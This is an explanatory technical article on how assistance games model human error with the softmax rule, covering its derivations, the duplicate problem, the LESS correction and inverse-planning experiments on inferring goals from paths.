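# Softmax and quantal-response models of human error in assistance games

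## What is an assistance game, and why does the assistant need a model of human error?

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and an AI assistant, which much of the literature calls the robot, work towards a goal that only the person knows. Both receive the same reward, but the assistant has to work out from the person's behaviour what earns that reward. Because people make mistakes, the assistant also needs a model of how their actions can depart from their goal. The usual model is the softmax rule, also known as Boltzmann or noisy rationality, in which people choose better actions more often than worse ones but choose none with certainty.

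The model has two origins. In 2007 Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, treated helping as a planning problem in which the other person's goal is hidden. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) named such problems hidden-goal Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is the standard model of step-by-step choice, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. A long journal version by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), under the 2007 title, tested the idea on tasks such as finding a folder on a computer desktop.

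Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from a different worry, that a powerful system might pursue an objective its designers had misstated, and reached nearly the same structure. Inverse reinforcement learning is the older task of recovering a reward function from behaviour. They point out that a robot should not simply adopt the recovered function as its own, since a robot that watches someone make coffee should not end up wanting coffee. Their robot has one fixed aim, to maximise the human's reward, and gets better at it as it learns what that reward is.

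### The parts of the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by these items:

- S, the set of world states, which both players see.
- A^H and A^R, the actions open to the human and to the assistant.
- T, the transition probabilities: how likely each next state is, given the present state and both players' actions.
- Θ, the set of possible goals. The true goal, θ (theta), stays fixed during the game, and only the human observes it.
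- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), the reward. Both players get the same number.
- P₀, a prior probability distribution over starting states and goals, which both players know.
- γ (gamma), a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The game begins with a starting state and a goal drawn at random from the prior. At each step the players act, see each other's action and collect the reward, and the world moves to its next state. In the original definition the players choose at the same time, whereas Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, have the human act first and the assistant respond. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, reduce the game to one exchange and repeat it over many rounds, with a preference that may change between rounds.

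A "goal" here is whatever set of numbers fixes the reward function, not necessarily a place or an object. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents a Minecraft game in which θ is the complete plan of a house on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Placing or breaking a block correctly earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, whereas most earlier studies had about ten or fewer goals.

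It may seem that the assistant could read the goal off its own score. In the standard game it cannot, because its choices may depend only on the states and actions so far. It is paid in a currency it never gets to count. (The repeated version by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues is an exception: there the assistant does see the reward after each round.)

The discussion below uses three more terms. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in every situation. The human's policy, π_H(a | s, θ), can depend on the goal θ, but the assistant's cannot. A *Q-value* is the total future reward expected from taking a certain action now and following a given policy afterwards. Q-values therefore include the later consequences of a mistake. For example, an action that carries no immediate penalty but locks the only door to the goal has a low Q-value. The assistant's *belief* is its probability distribution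 over goals.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best pair of policies depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about what the person wants. This makes the game much easier to solve than cooperative games with private information in general, though it is still hard. But because that belief holds everything the assistant has learned about the person, the assistant has no other record from which to correct an error in it.

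### How an action becomes evidence

When the human takes action a in state s, the assistant updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

new P(θ) = (1/Z) × old P(θ) × π_H(a | s, θ)

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. Fern and colleagues use the same update in their hidden-goal problems. It shifts weight from goals that made the action unlikely to goals that made it likely. If the assistant sees a change in the world but not the action that caused it, it adds up the terms for every action that could have produced the change.

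The last factor in the formula is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence supposing the hypothesis is true. In an assistance game, the likelihood is the human's policy. A step north counts in favour of the northern goal only if the assistant assumes that this person tends to walk towards what they want. If the person reliably walked the other way, the same step would be evidence for the southern goal, and if they moved at random, it would leave the assistant's belief unchanged. Fern and colleagues use a random human to prove that finding the best assistance is PSPACE-complete (as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory), even when the effect of every action is certain. In their proof, the human picks between two actions with equal probability, and the assistant learns nothing useful about the goal until the episode is over.

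The assistant also needs the human model to predict how the person will respond to its actions. To judge whether opening a door will help, for example, it must use the same policy to predict what the person will do once the door is open. Laidlaw and colleagues list the need for a human model as one of the two main reasons assistance games stayed small for so long, along with the difficulty of planning under uncertainty. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train chatbots, does not need a human model of this kind because it fits the system to people's ratings of its answers and does not have to predict how a person will respond to what the system does.

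The list above does not specify the human's policy. In the pure theory, that policy is part of the solution, the best play available to someone who knows θ and has a perfectly coordinated partner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that computing this optimal pair of policies is not the same as solving the game in practice, since real players cannot count on such coordination. Fern and colleagues instead included the human's policy in the definition of the problem, alongside the states and rewards, and remarked that it "need not be optimal in any sense". Designers of assistants for real people usually do the same. They fix a model of the human and then look for the assistant policy that earns the most reward alongside it.

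The assistant could estimate the model by counting how often the person took each action in each state under each goal, over many episodes in which the goal was revealed at the end. Fern and colleagues note that these frequencies converge on the true probabilities, but that convergence can be slow in practice, so the assistant performs poorly early on. One of their test games, in which the assistant opens doors for a person crossing a grid of 49 rooms, has 245 states and nine human actions, so even this small game requires 2,205 probabilities for each goal. A formula that generates all of these probabilities from a few assumptions is therefore useful, even if only as a starting point.

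### Why perfect choice is the wrong assumption

The simplest such formula is that people always take the best action. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, built a goal-inference method on it. Their method keeps a goal only if at least one optimal plan for that goal fits the observed actions. In their example, an agent moves through a set of rooms with three possible destinations, and two observed moves rule out one of them. The method works well as long as the agent is optimal.

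*Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, Ramírez and Geffner's next paper, illustrates the problem with a walker on an 11 by 11 grid with six possible goals. The walker reaches goal E, but not by a shortest path, and no optimal plan for any of the six goals fits the route. The 2009 method would therefore discard all six goals, including E.

Bayes' rule gives the same result. If the assistant assumes that people choose perfectly, every action short of the best has a likelihood of zero, so a single slip reduces the probability of the true goal to zero. Later updates can only multiply that zero, so no amount of good behaviour afterwards can bring the goal back. Once the person's actions have ruled out every goal, Z is zero and the posterior is undefined. Even a person who errs independently in 1 per cent of actions on average has a 63 per cent chance of making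 at least one error in any hundred actions.

Ramírez and Geffner fixed the method by making probability fall exponentially with cost. Roughly, the more it would cost the walker to reach a goal by the observed route, the less likely that route is under that goal. The revised method ranks the goals without discarding any, and by the eleventh step it ranks goal E first.

### The softmax rule

Applied to single actions, the same idea gives the softmax rule:

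π_H(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ))

The sum in the denominator runs over all the actions a′ available to the human, and exp(x) means e raised to the power x. The number β (beta) is the rationality parameter. At β = 0, every action is equally likely. As β goes to infinity, all the probability moves to the best action, or splits evenly between the best ones if several tie. For any finite β, every action has a probability above zero, so a mistake by the human lowers the probability the assistant assigns to the true goal but doesn't reduce it to zero.

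The probability of choosing one action over another depends only on the difference in their Q-values. If one action's Q-value is higher by d, that action is exp(β × d) times as likely to be chosen. Mistakes that lose a lot of value are therefore rarer than those that lose little. This has some intuitive appeal, but it doesn't settle whether there is a deeper reason for the exponential. A value of β can only be interpreted relative to the reward scale, because doubling every reward has the same effect on behaviour as doubling β.

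The Q-values in the rule are usually those of a person working alone. Fern and colleagues compute these values after removing the assistant's actions from the problem. Lazarski and Fisac use the word "solipsistic" for the resulting human, who makes errors but does not take the assistant into account.

Papers use different conventions for this parameter, so a reader who copies a value from one to another without checking can easily end up modeling a careful person as one who chooses at random. In the formula above, β is an inverse temperature, and a higher β means better choices. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) divides by β where others multiply, so that β = 0 is a perfectly rational human and β = ∞ a random one. Fern and colleagues write K and call it a temperature, yet a larger K brings choices closer to optimal, which is the opposite of what temperature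 does in physics. Game theorists, who know the rule as logit quantal response, write λ (lambda) instead of β.

The rule also assumes that the person knows, or acts as though they knew, what every action is worth, and errs only in choosing. Other papers make different assumptions. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models errors in planning, as when someone sets off for a gem, finds that a second door needs a key, and has to turn back. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) adds people who confuse their goal with a similar one. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, consider a person who is still finding out what they like, which breaks the assumption that the human knows θ. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), the assistant knows neither the person's rewards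 nor their biases. Softmax is the simplest of these models and has only one parameter.

### A two-goal example

A simple game with two goals, A and B, is enough to show what β does. The person wants one of the goals and moves towards A or B at each step. Moving towards the goal they want is worth 1 more than moving towards the other, whatever has happened before. The assistant sees the moves but doesn't know which goal the person wants.

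Since the two Q-values differ by exactly 1, the softmax rule reduces to

chance of a right move = 1 / (1 + exp(−β))

The last column of the table gives the probability that a person who wants A moves towards A, divided by the probability that a person who wants B makes the same move. This ratio equals exp(β).

| β | Right move | Wrong move | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
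| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 20 |

Suppose the person wants A, steps towards B by mistake, and then steps towards A. An assistant that assumes perfect choice gives A a probability of zero after the first step and rules out B after the second, so it considers no goal possible. An assistant that assumes β = 1 expects a person who wants A to make the mistaken first step about 27% of the time. At β = 3, it would expect this about 5% of the time, and would be much more confident that the person wanted B before seeing the second step.

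## Where does the softmax rule come from, and what does it assume about people?

In the two-goal example, an assistant that assumes β = 1 expects the person to make a wrong move 27% of the time. Whether a real person would err that often, or in that pattern, depends on why the formula should hold. Of the three main derivations, one starts from a regularity in how often people choose each option, one from random noise in how they judge the options, and one from the effort that thinking takes.

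### Luce's choice axiom

In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed as an axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is on offer. Someone who chooses tea twice as often as coffee when those are the only drinks will still do so when juice is added. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives.

A formula follows in a few lines. Pick any option r as a yardstick, and let v(x) be the odds of choosing x over r. Because these odds do not depend on the menu, v(x) is a single fixed number for each option. The probabilities within any menu must then be in proportion to the v's, and since they add up to 1:

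P(x) = v(x) / Σ v(y)

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) adds a further assumption to Luce's axiom, that an option's v is an exponential function of its reward. Any positive number is the exponential of some number, so the substantive claim is that this number is the reward multiplied by one constant β. Luce's axiom is equally compatible with v being the reward itself, provided rewards are positive. In that case, a person would choose an option with a reward of 1,001 over one with a reward of 1,000 only slightly more than half the time, compared with 73% of the time under softmax with β = 1.

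The axiom describes only how often a person chooses each option, not the mental process behind the choice. We therefore cannot use it to determine whether a departure from the best option comes from a slip, a shortage of time or something else.

### Noise in the person's judgement

An older idea, from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927, is that a person's valuation of each option wobbles from one occasion to the next, and that they take whichever looks best at the time. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, surveys the models that grew out of it, which economists call random utility models. In the notation used here:

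perceived value of a = Q(a) + ε(a)/β

Here ε(a) is random noise, drawn separately for each action. A small β magnifies the noise.

To get softmax, the noise must follow the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability that ε falls below y is exp(−e^(−y)). (McFadden calls it the Weibull distribution, a name that now usually means something else.) Action a wins at level t if its perceived value is t and every other action's is lower. Multiplying the probabilities gives:

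probability density of a winning at level t = exp(β Q(a)) × g(t)

Because g(t) is the same for every action, summing over all levels t makes each action's probability proportional to exp(β Q(a)), which is the softmax rule. McFadden also gives the converse, that only Gumbel noise produces the rule if the noise terms are independent and identically distributed.

This assumes a very particular shape for human error, and Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, remark that the shape has no clear economic or psychological justification. Thurstone used normal (bell-curve) noise, which gives the probit formula instead. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) also use normal noise in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, where a robot decides whether to act at once or defer to a human who can switch it off.

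The two formulas predict similar error rates when the mistake is small. If the noise has the same variance in both and β = 1, a person choosing between two options whose values differ by 1 picks the worse one 27% of the time under softmax and 29% under probit. For a difference of 10, softmax gives one error in about 22,000 choices and probit fewer than one in 50 million. An assistant that assumes normal noise is therefore much more likely to conclude, after a single very bad choice, that it was wrong about the person's goal.

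Random utility can also be read as a model in which nobody makes a mistake. McFadden points out that one person whose tastes fluctuate is formally equivalent to a population of people with different but fixed tastes, each of whom chooses perfectly. The "noise" is then what the observer doesn't know about them. In a single choice, someone who takes the long way round because they like the view looks the same as someone who took a wrong turn. An assistant that treats all such detours as errors will try to correct some choices that people wanted to make.

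### The cost of thinking

The third derivation does describe a person who reasons within limits. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start from a default policy p₀, which is what the person would do without evaluating the options at hand. Moving away from the default takes effort. The person chooses probabilities p to maximise:

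Σ p(a) Q(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) log[p(a) / p₀(a)]

The first sum is the expected value. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from p₀, which is zero when p equals p₀ and grows as p moves away from it. Ortega and Braun justify this measure with axioms about the resources needed to narrow down a set of possibilities. The amount must depend only on probabilities, add up over successive steps and be higher for less probable outcomes. Only a logarithm meets all three conditions, and 1/β is the utility subtracted per unit of information.

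The solution is:

p*(a) = p₀(a) exp(β Q(a)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, use the formula for p* to rewrite Q in the objective. The objective becomes (1/β) log Z minus 1/β times the KL divergence of p from p*. The first term does not depend on p, and the divergence is never negative, so the best the person can do is make it zero by choosing p = p*.

When the default gives every action equal probability, this becomes the ordinary softmax rule. Ortega and Braun note that quantal response models in game theory are this special case. Ichikawa (2026), in *Thermal Min-Max Games*, keeps the general form and gives each of two opponents a separate default and β.

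An assistant that leaves out the default would mistake the person's habits for preferences. In the two-goal example with β = 1, suppose that the person moves towards B 90% of the time when they aren't thinking. Even if they want A, they still move towards B 77% of the time. A step towards B therefore favours goal B by only 1.25 to 1, compared with 2.7 to 1 under an even default, while a step towards A favours goal A by 5.9 to 1.

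Matějka and McKay derive the same formula from a slightly different problem. Their decision-maker doesn't know what the options are worth but can find out, for instance by looking up a timetable or asking around. Learning carries a penalty proportional to the expected reduction in uncertainty, measured by entropy. This reduction is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions the person has to ask. The person chooses what to ask, then takes the option that looks best. They still make mistakes because some facts aren't worth the trouble of learning. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) likewise treats Ortega and Braun's KL term as a penalty for acquiring information.

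In this version, p₀ is the overall frequency with which the person picks each option, averaged over the situations they think they might be in. The model derives it from their prior beliefs and how hard information is to acquire, instead of taking it as an input. If the person can't tell the options apart beforehand, p₀ is the same for every option and the rule becomes plain softmax.

Both models replace one hard problem with another. Ortega and Braun acknowledge that consciously weighing the value of thinking against the effort it takes would be a harder calculation than looking for the best option. They avoid this by modelling a person who tries options at random, keeps the best so far and stops when time runs out. In this model, β corresponds to the number of tries.

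The analogy is loose. If there are two options and each try is equally likely to land on either, the person ends up with the worse one after m tries with probability (1/2)^m, however bad it is, whereas under softmax that probability falls as the loss grows. Ortega and Braun prove that the two distributions become close as the number of tries grows, but by then both put nearly all their weight on the best option.

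Choices alone don't show which explanation is true either. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for any one given prior, a rational inattention model can reproduce any random utility model with additive noise if the modeller picks a suitable measure of information cost. The explanations make different predictions when circumstances change. In Matějka and McKay's model, each unit of information has a cost, so the decision-maker thinks harder when more is at stake. If people instead have a fixed capacity for information, an alternative Matějka and McKay also discuss, doubling every reward leaves their error rate unchanged, whereas a softmax model with a constant β would wrongly predict fewer errors.

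### What the formula takes for granted

Whichever derivation one prefers, the plain softmax rule with a fixed β makes the same claims about behaviour.

The softmax rule assumes that people make serious errors less often than minor ones. If someone takes an action that would be disastrous under some goal, an assistant can therefore infer that they probably don't have that goal. It learns little from an action that would hardly matter. This seems right for someone who can see the disaster coming, but it fits badly with someone who has misread the situation, since they can deliberately choose an action without knowing that it will be ruinous.

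The softmax rule depends only on differences in value between options, so it gives the same error rate for a choice that could save one minute on a two-minute walk as for one that could save one minute on a ten-hour journey. Someone who judges savings as a proportion of the whole would choose the slower option much more often on the journey.

The softmax rule also assumes that errors are independent from one choice to the next, given the state and the goal. In random utility terms, the person draws fresh noise every time. This assumption lets the assistant multiply likelihoods. In the two-goal example with β = 1, ten steps towards B favour goal B by about 22,000 to 1. But if the person has a fixed quirk, as in McFadden's population reading, all ten steps may come from that quirk, in which case the assistant learns very little from the last nine.

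Finally, the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what other options are available. This is Luce's axiom again, and it holds however one derives softmax, as long as the values, β and the default stay the same. It is also the easiest of these claims to find counterexamples to.

### The duplicate problem

If a person chooses between an option worth 1 and an option worth 0, the softmax rule with β = 1 predicts that they will choose the better one 73% of the time. If the worse option is listed twice, as if it were two separate actions, the better option's probability falls to e/(e + 2), or 58%. If the worse option is listed ten times, it falls to 21%. The predictions differ only because of how the programmer listed the options, since the person and the world are the same in all three cases.

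Listing an option twice also changes what the assistant learns in an assistance game. In the two-goal example, a step in either direction favours the corresponding goal by 2.7 to 1. If the programmer lists the step towards B twice, a step towards A favours goal A by 3.7 to 1, while a step towards B favours goal B by only 2.0 to 1. The assistant then learns too much from a step towards A and too little from a step towards B.

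The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book. In the usual illustration, a traveller is indifferent between a train and a red bus and takes each half the time. The operator then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. If the traveller doesn't care about colour, the softmax rule gives each of the three options a probability of one third. The sensible prediction is one half for the train and one quarter for each bus.

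A different noise distribution doesn't help by itself. McFadden explains why with a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour. If children choose evenly between the pony and either bicycle, and evenly between the two bicycles, then any rule that depends only on average values must give all three the same value, and so the same probability when all three are on offer. This applies to a probit with independent noise as much as to softmax. The rule has to represent the similarity between the bicycles. McFadden's preferred candidate was normal noise that is correlated between similar options, but in 1976 it took too much computation to use with more than four options.

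The default policy can also correct for duplicate options. If p₀ gives the better option one half and each copy of the worse option one quarter, the better option is still chosen 73% of the time. With a fixed default, the modeller has to set this split by hand. In Matějka and McKay's model, it follows from the theory, because a person who knows beforehand that two options will have the same value treats them as one. The effect is graded, so the more closely the two buses' speeds are correlated, the less often the traveller takes either of them.

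In their model, unlike in any random utility model, adding a new option can make an old one more popular. Suppose a safe option pays 1/2, and a risky one pays 1 in an unlikely state and 0 otherwise. The person takes the safe option without checking which state holds. Now add a third option that would bring a large gain in one state and an equally large loss in the other. This makes it worth finding out which state holds, and if it is the unlikely one, the person may take the risky option.

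### Discounting similar trajectories

For a robot that watches people move, duplicates are everywhere. Between any two paths of an arm across a table there are endless others that differ by a millimetre. Bobu and colleagues argue that Luce's rule was made for separate, distinct options and that roboticists had carried it over to continuous movement without adjusting it. Their replacement, LESS (for "limiting errors due to similar selections"), divides each trajectory's softmax weight by the amount of company it has:

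p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / (total similarity of ξ to all available trajectories)

Here ξ (xi) is a whole trajectory and R is its reward, with β absorbed into the scale. Similarity depends on features such as the distance from an obstacle. It is highest when two trajectories have identical features and falls along a bell curve as their features differ. The width of the curve determines how different two trajectories must be to count as separate options, and the method sets it automatically from a sample of trajectories. In the duplicate example, the method halves the weight of each copy of the worse option, which restores the 73%.

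Bobu and colleagues first tested the idea on people. They recruited 80 participants online, excluded three who failed an attention check, and showed each of them one of two grids with an obstacle in the middle. The control grid had two equally short routes, one on the left and one on the right, and a bad route that served as the attention check. Participants took the left route 47.5% of the time. The other grid had two more equally short routes on the right. Based on the control result, softmax predicts that the left route's share would fall to 23% on this grid, while LESS predicts no change. The observed share was 41%.

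That differs significantly from the softmax prediction but not from the LESS one. But only 37 people saw the second grid, so the result depends on about 15 people going left, where softmax predicted eight or nine and LESS predicted 17 or 18. Participants also preferred one of the three right-hand routes, which neither model predicted. The experiment is good evidence that softmax overcounts similar routes in this task, but weaker evidence that LESS corrects for this by the right amount.

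Bobu and colleagues then used simulations to test inference. They generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model and tried to recover the goal using each model in turn. Inference was better when it used the model that had generated the data, whichever that was. So the case for LESS depends on people choosing as LESS predicts.

The simulations also show the uneven learning from the two-goal example on a larger scale. Softmax learns too little from a demonstration with many near neighbours, because each neighbour adds to the denominator, and too much from a demonstration with few. In one case the demonstrations disagreed about whether to avoid a second obstacle, and LESS remained split between two goals. Softmax ignored the demonstrations from the crowded region and became confident in one goal. That goal was correct, but softmax would have been just as confident in the wrong one if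 the other demonstrations had been in the crowded region instead.

Twelve people then guided a real robot arm as it carried a coffee mug, keeping it close to the table, away from a laptop or away from their own bodies. Nobody knew the true reward, so Bobu and colleagues measured consistency instead of accuracy. No computer can sum over every possible arm movement, so programmers use a random sample, and a good method should reach much the same conclusion from any sample. In the laptop task, with one demonstration at a time, LESS was more consistent than softmax for samples of 10, 30 and 100 trajectories, but the two didn't differ significantly at 300 or 1,000. The table task showed a similar trend, but in the body task the only significant difference was at 1,000.

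When Bobu and colleagues pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, softmax was the more consistent of the two methods. They think this is because a few demonstrations from sparse regions dominate the softmax result every time. If so, the consistency is not evidence of accuracy. They leave open which method is better when there are many varied demonstrations.

LESS also requires someone to choose which features make two trajectories similar. A robot that lacks a feature people use may treat routes as similar when people see them as quite different. In a simulation where the robot lacked two such features, LESS still outperformed softmax, but the simulated people chose according to LESS, and Bobu and colleagues advise taking the result "with a grain of salt". If the missing features made every option look clearly different to people, their choices would come close to plain softmax, and discounting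 for similarity could make the inference worse.

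## How does an assistant infer a goal from imperfect actions?

The softmax rule gives the probability of an action when the person's goal is known, but an assistant sees the actions and has to infer the goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, infer the goal by planning for every candidate goal and checking how well each plan matches what the person did.

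### Inverse planning step by step

The calculation has four steps:

1. For each candidate goal, compute the Q-value of every action by solving the planning problem that a person with that goal would face.
2. Use the softmax rule to turn the Q-values into action probabilities.
3. For each goal, multiply together the probabilities of the actions the person took, then multiply by the goal's prior probability.
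4. Divide each result by the sum of all the results, so that the beliefs add up to 1.

Baker and colleagues apply this to a figure crossing a grid. Each step carries a penalty of 1 (√2 for a diagonal step) until the figure reaches its goal, so an action's Q-value is minus the expected total penalty for the rest of the journey. The evidence an action provides about the goal depends on what else the figure could have done. Suppose that goal B lies behind a wall with a gap in it, and the figure walks around the wall. Going through the gap would have been a shorter way to B, so the detour has low Q-values under B, and B becomes less probable. If the wall has no gap, the same walk is the shortest way to B and doesn't lower B's probability.

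The two-goal example skips the planning, because it fixes the difference in Q-values at 1. A right move has probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−β)). If the person has made n_A moves towards A and n_B towards B, the likelihood is p^(n_A) × (1 − p)^(n_B) under goal A, and the same with the exponents swapped under goal B. With an even prior, the belief is:

belief in A = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(n_A − n_B)))

| Lead of A (n_A − n_B) | β = 0.2 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
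|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.993 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.99995 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.993 | above 0.9999 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.99995 | above 0.9999 |

At β = 5, one move makes the assistant almost certain of the goal, while at β = 0.2 it needs a lead of 25 moves to be equally sure.

Only the lead counts, so six moves towards A and five towards B produce the same belief as a single move towards A. At β = 5 the assistant is 99.3% sure that the goal is A, even though a person who wanted A would make exactly five wrong moves in eleven only about six times in a billion. The sum in step 4 shows that neither goal explains the behaviour well, but dividing by it removes that information and leaves only a comparison between the goals.

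The assistant can also predict the next move by averaging the predictions for each goal, weighted by its belief in that goal. After one move towards A at β = 1, the probability that the next move is also towards A is 0.73 × 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.27, or about 61%.

Step 1 requires solving a separate planning problem for every goal. That is easy with three goals on a grid and impossible with the 10^400 possible houses in the Minecraft game. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, note that exact inference is often intractable, so researchers approximate it or look only for the reward function that makes the behaviour most probable. An assistant that keeps only this best guess loses its measure of how uncertain it should be.

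### Three versions of the softmax likelihood

Researchers who call a person "Boltzmann-rational" may mean any of three formulas. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) remark in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that several groups arrived at softmax models at about the same time and for different reasons.

- Softmax over actions: the person chooses one action at a time, with probability proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)). Baker and colleagues use this version, as did Ramachandran and Amir when they introduced Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in 2007.
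- Softmax over trajectories: the person chooses a whole path ξ at once, with probability proportional to exp(β R(ξ)), where R is the path's total reward. Ziebart and colleagues made this version popular in 2008 under the name maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning.
- Soft Bellman, also known as maximum causal entropy: the person chooses one action at a time, but a different formula gives the value of the situations that the action leads to.

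The soft Bellman formulas are:

Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × expected V_soft(next state)

V_soft(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q_soft(s, a))

V_soft is the average value of a softmax choice plus a bonus of 1/β times its entropy, a measure of how evenly the person spreads their choices. (Ghosal and colleagues use this version for demonstrations but print the bonus without the 1/β, which matches the formula above only at β = 1.)

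In the two-goal example, all three versions agree, since no move changes what the person can do next. They come apart as soon as one action leaves more options open than another. Suppose that a person stands before two doors. The left door leads straight to the goal. The right door leads to a room with two exits, one of which reaches the goal at no extra cost, while the other costs 1 more. With β = 1 and no discounting, the probability of choosing the right door is:

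| Version | Right door |
|---|---|
| Actions, assuming perfect choices afterwards | 50% |
| Actions, assuming further mistakes afterwards | 43% |
| Whole trajectories | 58% |
| Soft Bellman | 58% |

The models in the first two rows both use a softmax over actions, but their Q-values are based on different assumptions about the person's later choices. Ramachandran and Amir assume that these choices will be optimal, which makes both doors equally good. In the earlier paper *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe compute the expected cost for a person who continues to make softmax errors. Someone who goes through the right door may then take the worse exit, so the right door is less attractive.

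In the other two versions, the bad exit has the opposite effect and makes the right door more likely to be chosen. Under softmax over trajectories, it adds a third path, and two of the three paths start on the right. Under soft Bellman, it adds to the entropy bonus. This is the duplicate problem again. If both exits were equally good, these two versions would give the right door a probability of 67% at any β, while both action versions would keep it at 50%.

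When each action has only one possible outcome, as here, softmax over trajectories and soft Bellman always agree. When chance is involved, they can differ widely. Suppose a person can do nothing, which is worth 0, or take a bet that wins 2 or loses 2 on a coin toss. The bet's expected value is also 0, so at β = 1 soft Bellman and both action versions predict that the person will take it half the time. Softmax over trajectories predicts 79%, even after weighting each outcome by its probability, because the winning trajectory has a very large exponential weight. In effect, it treats the person as having some control over the coin. If the person declines the bet, an assistant using this version would count that as evidence, by 2.4 to 1, that they don't care about the stakes, while under the other versions it would not be evidence either way.

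Ghosal and colleagues model demonstrations action by action because people cannot select a trajectory in advance when the outcomes are random. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a single choice among whole trajectories, but mention the version with Q-values as an alternative. Softmax over trajectories is hard to defend for an assistant that watches a person in an unpredictable environment. The choice between the other versions depends on whether people steer away from places where they might slip, which we can't tell from the formulas alone.

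### What people infer from a path

Baker and colleagues tested whether people infer goals by inverse planning. In their first experiment, 16 people watched animations of an "alien" moving across a 17-by-9 grid. The grid had three marked goals and a wall, which sometimes had a gap in it. Each of the 99 animations paused before the alien reached a goal, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In the second experiment, 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and rated how likely each goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched an alien travel to a single visible goal up to four times from different places. They then judged whether, from a new starting point, it would go directly to the goal or pass through a spot that it might have been visiting on purpose.

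The experiments compared four models of what the alien might want. All four use softmax and differ only in how they treat the goal. The table lists each model's cross-validated correlation with people's average judgements, and the best-fitting β where the paper reports one.

| Model | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 (β = 0.5) | 0.57 (β = 0.5) | −0.03 |
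| A goal that may change on the way | 0.97 (β = 2) | 0.95 (β = 0.5) | 0.54 |
| A goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 (β = 2.5) | 0.58 (β = 1) | 0.96 (β = 5) |
| Only the latest move counts | 0.96 (β = 2.5) | 0.91 (β = 2.5) | 0.54 |

The two-goal formula comes from the model with one fixed goal, which has trouble when the alien turns towards a different goal. It can only explain the turn as noise, so it needs a β as low as 0.5 in the first experiment. When the model allows the alien to change goals, the best β for the same human ratings rises to 2. At β = 2, an action that adds one step to the journey is 7.4 times less likely than the best action, compared with 1.6 times at β = 0.5. A fitted β therefore depends on how much of the behaviour the rest of the model can explain, and an assistant with too simple a list of goals will overestimate how erratic people are.

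The best β also changed with the task. Baker and colleagues suggest the value was lower in the second experiment partly because participants learned from the instructions that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go. In the third experiment, the paths were tidier and the best β was 5.

In the first experiment, a rule that counts only the latest move did almost as well as the best model, since the alien was usually heading straight for its goal. The difference came from a small group of animations. In some of them, the alien walked around a wall that had a gap and then made a move that fitted goals A and B equally well. People remembered the detour and rated A nearly twice as likely as B, whereas the rule gave them about the same probability.

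The third experiment raises a further problem, because a long enough list of stops can explain any path. A prior that favours simple goals limits this. In the earlier paper by Baker and colleagues, 16 people watched a mouse run repeatedly to some cheese, always through the same unmarked spot. At first they expected it to go straight to the cheese from a new starting point. With each run they became more confident that it would pass through the spot again, as Bayes' rule predicts when a complicated goal starts with a low prior but fits the evidence better.

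These results support inverse planning as an account of how people interpret movement on a small grid. An assistant needs the error rate of the person it is helping, which these results don't measure. The researchers drew the paths themselves, and β measures the noise that observers attributed to an imaginary alien.

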